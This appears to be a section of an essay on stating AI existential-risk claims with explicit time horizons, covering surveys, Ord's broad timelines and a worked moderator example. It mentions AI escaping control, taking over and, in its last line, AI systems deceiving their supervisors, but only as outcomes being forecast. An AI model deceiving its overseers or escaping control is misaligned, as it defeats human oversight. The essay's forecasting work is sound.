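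Some of the disagreement about escape may still be about time. Bristow and colleagues describe one camp that thinks people will "eventually" be able to build AI they can't control, and another that thinks the chance is negligible "in the foreseeable future". Both camps could be right, like the two engineers at the start, because they may be talking about different periods.

Sætra and Danaher suggest that the camps use a method from business, in which managers place every risk on a grid by how likely and how damaging it is. In their tentative version, extinction caused by AI is unlikely but would be enormously damaging, while bias is almost certain but less damaging. They compare the situation to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills, another worries about whether the business can survive the move away from carbon, and a competent board would deal with both.

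The grid could help two people see whether they disagree about likelihood or damage. It doesn't provide a way to compare a near-certain harm to a minority with a small chance of harm to everyone. It also won't satisfy critics who object to the discussion itself, and Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that such critics are unlikely to fill it in. Bryson accused the signatories of trying to shape regulation in their own interest, and other critics regard talk of extinction as the product of a dangerous ideology.

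The two camps also argue about whether they are competing. If public attention and research money are limited, a warning about extinction may take some of both away from work on bias. But both camps gain if a warning about one danger makes governments take AI more seriously in general. Bristow and colleagues note that the two camps already support many of the same policies, so someone could share the critics' priorities and still back the same laws as the people they criticise.

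### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over many years rather than pick a date, because experts disagree so much and are individually so unsure. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is already doubling the pace of science and technology.

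When people reduce a wide range of possible dates to one number, they can appear to disagree when they don't. Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast's most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. One person could summarise that forecast as "it might happen in two years" and another as "it probably won't happen in two years", and both would be right.

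Ord thinks people often disagree about which part of a forecast to emphasize. Those who worry about extinction stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much if it happened. More cautious people stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's forecast, so two people who accepted it could still argue about which one to repeat.

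Ord also warns against two ways of misusing the uncertainty. A minister might hear that experts can't rule out a late date and plan as if it were certain. Or the minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord thinks that is unlikely to happen until AI is already changing the world, when it will be too late for anything but hasty measures.

Ord recommends preparing for both early and late dates. He gives early arrival extra weight because people would be least prepared for it. But he thinks many people who work on AI risk have taken this too far and neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so if the book would be useless once it arrives, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise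 have had. For someone whose median estimate for transformative AI is 2030, the book would keep less than half.

People with Ord's exact forecast could still disagree about whether to write the book or do a quicker project. Suppose the book does 10 units of good if AI comes after five years and none if it comes sooner, so that it is worth 8 on average. If a quick project does 5 units of good in either case, the book is the better choice. But someone might think the quick project would do much more good if AI came early, because so few other preparations would be in place. If it would do 20 units of good in that case, its average would also be 8, so the quick project is the better choice only for people who put the figure above 20.

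## How can a claim about AI risk be given an explicit horizon?

People can give a claim about AI risk an explicit horizon by saying how likely a precisely defined outcome is by each of several dates. If they also say when they expect powerful AI and how dangerous it would be, they can usually see what they disagree about. Six methods help with this, and researchers have tried most of them in surveys, though usually one or two at a time and sometimes only on questions about economics or exchange rates.

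Suppose that at the end of 2026 Iris says, "AI is an existential threat," and Omar replies, "No, it isn't." A moderator takes them through all six methods.

### Three dates instead of one

The moderator first asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by three dates, one of them far off:

| By the end of | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 16% | 2% |
| 2056 | 22% | 3% |
| 2126 | 23% | 7% |

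She also asks what period each had in mind when they first spoke. Iris was thinking of the next hundred years and Omar of the next ten, so their first estimates, 23% and 2%, covered different periods and were 21 percentage points apart. When both estimates cover the same hundred years, the gap is 16 points.

The near date shows whether Iris or Omar thinks the danger is urgent, and the far date shows whether they disagree only about timing. Their estimates for 2126 are still far apart, so they seem to disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen at all.

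Asking about several dates is a well-tried method. The AI Impacts survey asked about three dates for high-level machine intelligence, and the 2022 forecasting tournament asked about three for catastrophe. The method takes longer than asking for a single p(doom), and the choice of years may anchor people's answers.

### The same question the other way round

Next the moderator gives each of them a probability and asks what year their estimate reaches it. Iris says hers reaches 20% in 2050, which fits her earlier answers. Omar says his reaches 5% in 2056, but he has just given 3% for that year. If his estimate rises steadily between the last two dates he gave estimates for, it reaches 5% only in about 2091. When the moderator shows him both answers, he decides that 3% was too low and changes it to 5%.

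She couldn't have used the 50% level usual in AGI surveys, because neither of them expects the risk to get that high. A designer has to choose levels that people think the risk might reach, and has to allow "never" as an answer.

In the AI Impacts survey, switching between the two forms of the question moved the even-odds date from 20 years away to 40. Each person answered only one form, so nobody could notice the conflict in their own views. Adamczewski points out that respondents also never saw the curves the team fitted to their answers.

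Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, both by giving values for fixed probabilities and by giving probabilities for fixed values. People's accuracy in the first survey had a correlation of 0.58 with their accuracy in the fifth when the question fixed the probabilities, but only 0.26 when it fixed the values. The fixed-probability form is therefore better at identifying skilled forecasters, though that doesn't prove it gives more accurate dates for AI. It also confused some people, who gave values that fell as the probability rose, which is impossible, but a computer can catch that mistake immediately.

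Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also tried the revision step in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They invited participants whose forecasts contradicted one another to change their answers. The group results hardly changed, but in a dispute between two people, one corrected answer can matter a great deal.

The Delphi method goes further by showing experts anonymous feedback from the rest of the group before they answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI's future. Delphi aims at consensus, and some participants may change their answers just to fit in. That is a drawback for a moderator who wants to find out where people differ, so she should show Omar his own contradiction before she shows him Iris's numbers.

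### Yearly risk for each period

Using the formula for yearly risk from earlier, the moderator works out the average risk in each period, including Omar's correction:

| Period | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 1.7% a year | 0.20% a year |
| 2037–2056 | 0.37% a year | 0.16% a year |
| 2057–2126 | 0.018% a year | 0.030% a year |

For the first ten years, Iris's estimate of the yearly risk is more than eight times Omar's. After 2056, his estimate is higher than hers. Although Omar had said that AI isn't a threat, he thinks people in 2100 will be in more danger each year than Iris thinks they will.

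AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the size of the risk of catastrophe, but the same conversion shows that both groups expected the yearly risk to be lower in the second half of the century. This decline is not visible in the cumulative figures. The median AI expert's forecasts imply a yearly risk of 0.24% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.15% between 2050 and 2100. The median superforecaster's forecasts imply 0.036% and 0.028% for the same periods.

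The method needs no extra questions, but rounding can distort the results. If Omar had said 6% for 2126 instead of 7%, his yearly risk for the last period would have halved and fallen below Iris's. An average also hides changes within a period, such as a few very dangerous years followed by decades of safety. It is still unknown whether seeing yearly risks helps people understand each other better.

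### Whether AGI comes, and when

Iris and Omar both think the danger comes from AGI. The moderator defines it as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and asks how likely it is to exist by the end of 2126. Both say 80%. She then asks when they expect it, assuming it arrives by then. Iris's median year is 2036 and Omar's is 2056. Finally, she asks them to divide their 80% among the three periods:

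| AGI arrives in | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 40% | 10% |
| 2037–2056 | 30% | 30% |
| 2057–2126 | 10% | 40% |
| Not by the end of 2126 | 20% | 20% |

They agree about whether AGI will come and disagree about when, so this part of their argument is a timing dispute.

The Forecasting Research Institute split the question this way for its expert panel in 2026. People who doubt that AGI will come can then state their doubt as a probability, instead of answering "never" or inventing a very late date.

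The drawback of a conditional forecast is that readers tend to drop the "if". The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it arrives before 2100. A journalist could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", although the two answers together imply that the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

### How dangerous AGI would be if it came then

The moderator now asks how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives in each period. To keep the arithmetic simple, Iris and Omar assume that AI can't cause a catastrophe without AGI, and that any catastrophe happens in the period when AGI arrives.

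| If AGI arrives in | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 40% | 20% |
| 2037–2056 | 20% | 10% |
| 2057–2126 | 10% | 5% |

Iris gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and catastrophe a 40% chance if it does. The product is 16%, which matches her original figure for 2036. The rest of their answers are consistent too. Most people's answers wouldn't be at first, and the moderator would have to ask them which number they wanted to change.

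Iris and Omar both think AGI would be safer if it came later, because people would have longer to prepare. But for any given arrival date, Iris appears to think the danger is twice as great as Omar does.

Karger and colleagues tested a similar method on economic forecasts. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, then asked for forecasts of growth, employment and inequality under each. This separated disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. In the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given pace accounted for about 16% of the variance, and disagreement about the pace accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

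The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% under rapid progress. Because the difference is small, even people who disagree widely about the chance of rapid progress will give similar overall growth forecasts. This needn't be true of catastrophe forecasts. Iris thinks AGI would be four times as dangerous if it came in the next ten years as it would be after 2056, so her forecast depends much more on the date.

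Conditional questions are also hard to answer consistently. On some questions, the team had to exclude up to 21% of the economists' forecasts because the economist's overall forecast was inconsistent with their forecast for rapid progress. People can also picture different things under the same condition. Each of the team's scenarios combined software with robots, and many participants who departed from the descriptions imagined faster progress in software and slower in robotics.

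The institute has also asked about catastrophe under slow and rapid scenarios, as described earlier. Those scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030, whereas the moderator asked how the danger changes if AGI arrives in 2035, 2050 or 2100.

### Fixing the outcome as tightly as the date

The moderator finally asks what each of them meant by an existential catastrophe. Omar meant that everyone dies, while Iris also included humanity permanently losing control of its future.

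She asks Iris and Omar about both outcomes. For extinction alone, Iris halves every number in her last table, and the results match Omar's exactly. When Omar includes permanent loss of control, he doubles his numbers and they match Iris's original table. They had agreed all along about how dangerous AGI would be. Two real people would rarely give estimates that match this exactly, but they could easily make the same mistake of estimating different outcomes. Iris and Omar answered five rounds of questions without noticing it, so in practice a moderator should settle which outcome is meant before asking anything else.

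A good definition specifies how many people must die or what they must lose, how quickly, for how long, and whether AI has to be the direct cause. In the 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned participants, the ratio between the two sides' estimates fell from about 170 to 4.6 when researchers used a wider set of outcomes.

A tight definition leaves out things people care about. If a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kills fewer people doesn't count. Some outcomes are too vague to define tightly, so someone has to judge whether they have happened. The institute's own panel judges its AGI question, so the 80% is strictly the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

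### What Iris and Omar disagreed about

The moderator can now remove one difference at a time:

| What she compares | Iris | Omar | Gap | What the last step removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their opening claims | 23% | 2% | 21 points | |
| The same period, to 2126 | 23% | 7% | 16 points | A verbal dispute about the period (5 points) |
| The same outcome as well | 23% | 14% | 9 points | A confusion about what "existential" covers (7 points) |
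| The same dates for AGI as well | 23% | 23% | 0 points | A timing dispute about AGI (9 points) |

More than half of the original gap came from differences in what their words meant, and the rest came from differences in when they expect AGI. The exact shares depend on the order of the steps. If the moderator had matched the AGI dates before the outcomes, the dates would have accounted for 4.5 points and the outcomes for 11.5.

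Someone using only the first method would have misclassified this dispute. The estimates for 2126 stayed far apart, which usually means that people disagree about whether something will happen. Iris and Omar do disagree about that, by nine points, but only because they expect AGI at different times and both think it would be more dangerous if it came early. Agreeing on when AGI will arrive would settle their dispute.

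They might still disagree about how much governments should spend on prevention. The six methods would not explain why, because they measure only what people expect. The moderator would have to ask separately how much each person cares about distant harm.

### How to report the answers

Adamczewski recommends summarizing a survey with two dates, their probabilities and the range of expert opinion, rather than only the year by which experts see an even chance of advanced AI. For his combined forecast of when machines could do all tasks or occupations, he suggests saying that the median expert thinks it 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He would add that the middle half of experts gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

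The median year alone, 2073, doesn't show how unsure the typical expert is (2048 to 2103) or how much experts disagree with one another (1% to 60%).

When space is very limited, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This shorter version leaves out the disagreement among experts and makes it easy to forget the 20% chance that automation becomes feasible before 2048, which is the number that matters most to someone worried about being unprepared.

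The two points still depend on the analyst's choices, especially the earlier one. The survey team's own curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, 17 years before Adamczewski's combined curve, but the two curves reach 80% only seven years apart. Adamczewski is very confident that reports should show the range of opinion, but only moderately confident about combining tasks with occupations. He also admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since the survey didn't ask anyone directly about 2048 or 2103.

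The same advice works for one person's view of risk. A newspaper could write that Iris sees a 16% chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity by 2036, and a 23% chance that it will do so by 2126. That single sentence includes the dates, so readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a claim about extinction this decade.

### When a forecast of a vote became a probability

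The results of a careful survey can still be misstated. In the first report on the institute's expert panel, published in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

The panel had answered a different question, about what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. After readers pointed this out, the team corrected the report within weeks. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

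The two statements can differ a good deal. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. On average, she expects 26% of them to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), but if she gives the most likely result, she will say 10%. A colleague who is certain that progress won't be rapid could also say 26%, if he expects that many panelists to judge wrongly. Readers therefore can't infer from the answers alone what either forecaster believes about AI.

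The institute had good reason to ask how the panel would vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. A survey can ask both how likely rapid progress is, to find out what people believe, and how the panel will vote, to get forecasts that can be scored.

Karger and colleagues asked in their survey how likely each scenario was to be the panel's most common choice. The answer is a probability, but it still combines a view about AI with a view about the panel.

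### A short form

A moderator, journalist or survey designer could use these questions, changing the years to suit:

1. What exactly would happen, and who would decide whether it had?
2. How likely is it by the end of 2036, 2056 and 2126?
3. In what year would your estimate reach 5%, or would it never do so?
4. How likely is AGI, on a stated definition, by the end of 2126? If it comes by then, how likely is each period?
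5. How likely is the outcome if AGI arrives in each period?
6. Do your answers fit together? If not, which would you change?
7. What should governments do about it this year?

The moderator of a live debate won't have time for all seven, but she can still ask, "What would happen, and how likely is it by 2036 and by 2126?" A journalist who can't reach a speaker to ask for a date can write that the speaker didn't give one. Survey designers should keep people's original answers as well as their revised ones, so that others can see how much the checking changed.

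It may also help to ask each person to guess the other's answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers and members of the public when there would be an even chance of an AI with subjective experience. The median answer in both groups was 2050, but each group tended to expect an earlier date from the other. The median researcher guessed that the public would say 2040, and the median member of the public guessed that researchers would say 2035.

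The form is only a proposal, but it would be simple to test. Researchers could pair people who disagree about AI risk and have half the pairs fill in the form together while the other half talk freely for the same amount of time. Everyone would then guess their partner's answers to new questions. If the form works, the people who used it should guess more accurately.

### Are far-off numbers spurious precision?

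In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on numbers like these. They call them "pseudo-quantification", meaning speculation presented as measurement. They accept that solid evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but say that governments have to choose which risks to act on and don't worry much about some, such as an alien invasion.

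*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool among several, alongside scenario planning and predictions in words. It argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track whose predictions about AI progress turn out right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong when a government wants to use probability estimates to set a budget. A government that believed the risk was 7% might spend many times as much as one that believed it was 0.1%, and nobody can show which figure is right. Estimates of small probabilities are especially easy to shift. When members of the public saw examples of rare events, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

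Finding out what two people disagree about takes much less precision. Suppose Iris had said only that AGI was "a bit less likely than not" by 2036, and Omar that it was "unlikely". The moderator would still have seen that they disagreed about when it would come. The comparison of yearly risks after 2056 is the main result that depends on exact figures, so the moderator should give it little weight. People who dislike false precision can choose from broad ranges such as "under 1%", "1% to 5%" and "5% to 20%".

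Refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesswork either. Omar's "No, it isn't" was also a guess about the future. He sounded confident that AI was safe, but once he and Iris were answering the same question, he put the risk by 2126 at 14%.

### Can anyone score them in time?

Few people who make a forecast for 2126 will live to see whether it was right, and nobody will if AI kills everyone. Scoring therefore can't directly hold forecasters accountable for such forecasts the way it can for forecasts about next year's elections.

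One response is to score forecasts on questions that resolve sooner and whose answers should change the distant forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions. They came up with 75 whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk, and estimated how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

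This helps only a little. Even the best such question in the 2023 debate was expected to narrow a typical gap of nearly 23 points by only about one point. The tournament's more accurate forecasters were also not clearly more or less worried about the long term than the others.

Breaking a dispute into parts can provide evidence sooner, because the part that people disagree about may be closer than the catastrophe itself. Iris and Omar disagree only about when AGI will arrive. Iris gives it a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and Omar gives it 10%, so they will have useful evidence by then. Someone who initially trusted them equally should be 80% confident in Iris's forecast if AGI arrives by that date, and 40% confident if it doesn't.

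Their own disagreement about the hundred-year risk would also nearly disappear by 2036, as long as neither changed their mind about how dangerous AGI is. If AGI arrives by then, both put the chance of catastrophe at 40%. If it doesn't, Iris would put the remaining risk up to 2126 at about 12% and Omar would put it at about 11%.

The danger estimates would be harder to score. If AGI arrived in 2035 and no catastrophe followed, that would fit an estimate of 40% almost as well as one of 20%. An onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right would lower their confidence in the 40% estimate only from 50% to about 43%. People who disagree about the danger would need evidence from AI development itself, such as whether AI systems try to deceive the people who supervise them.
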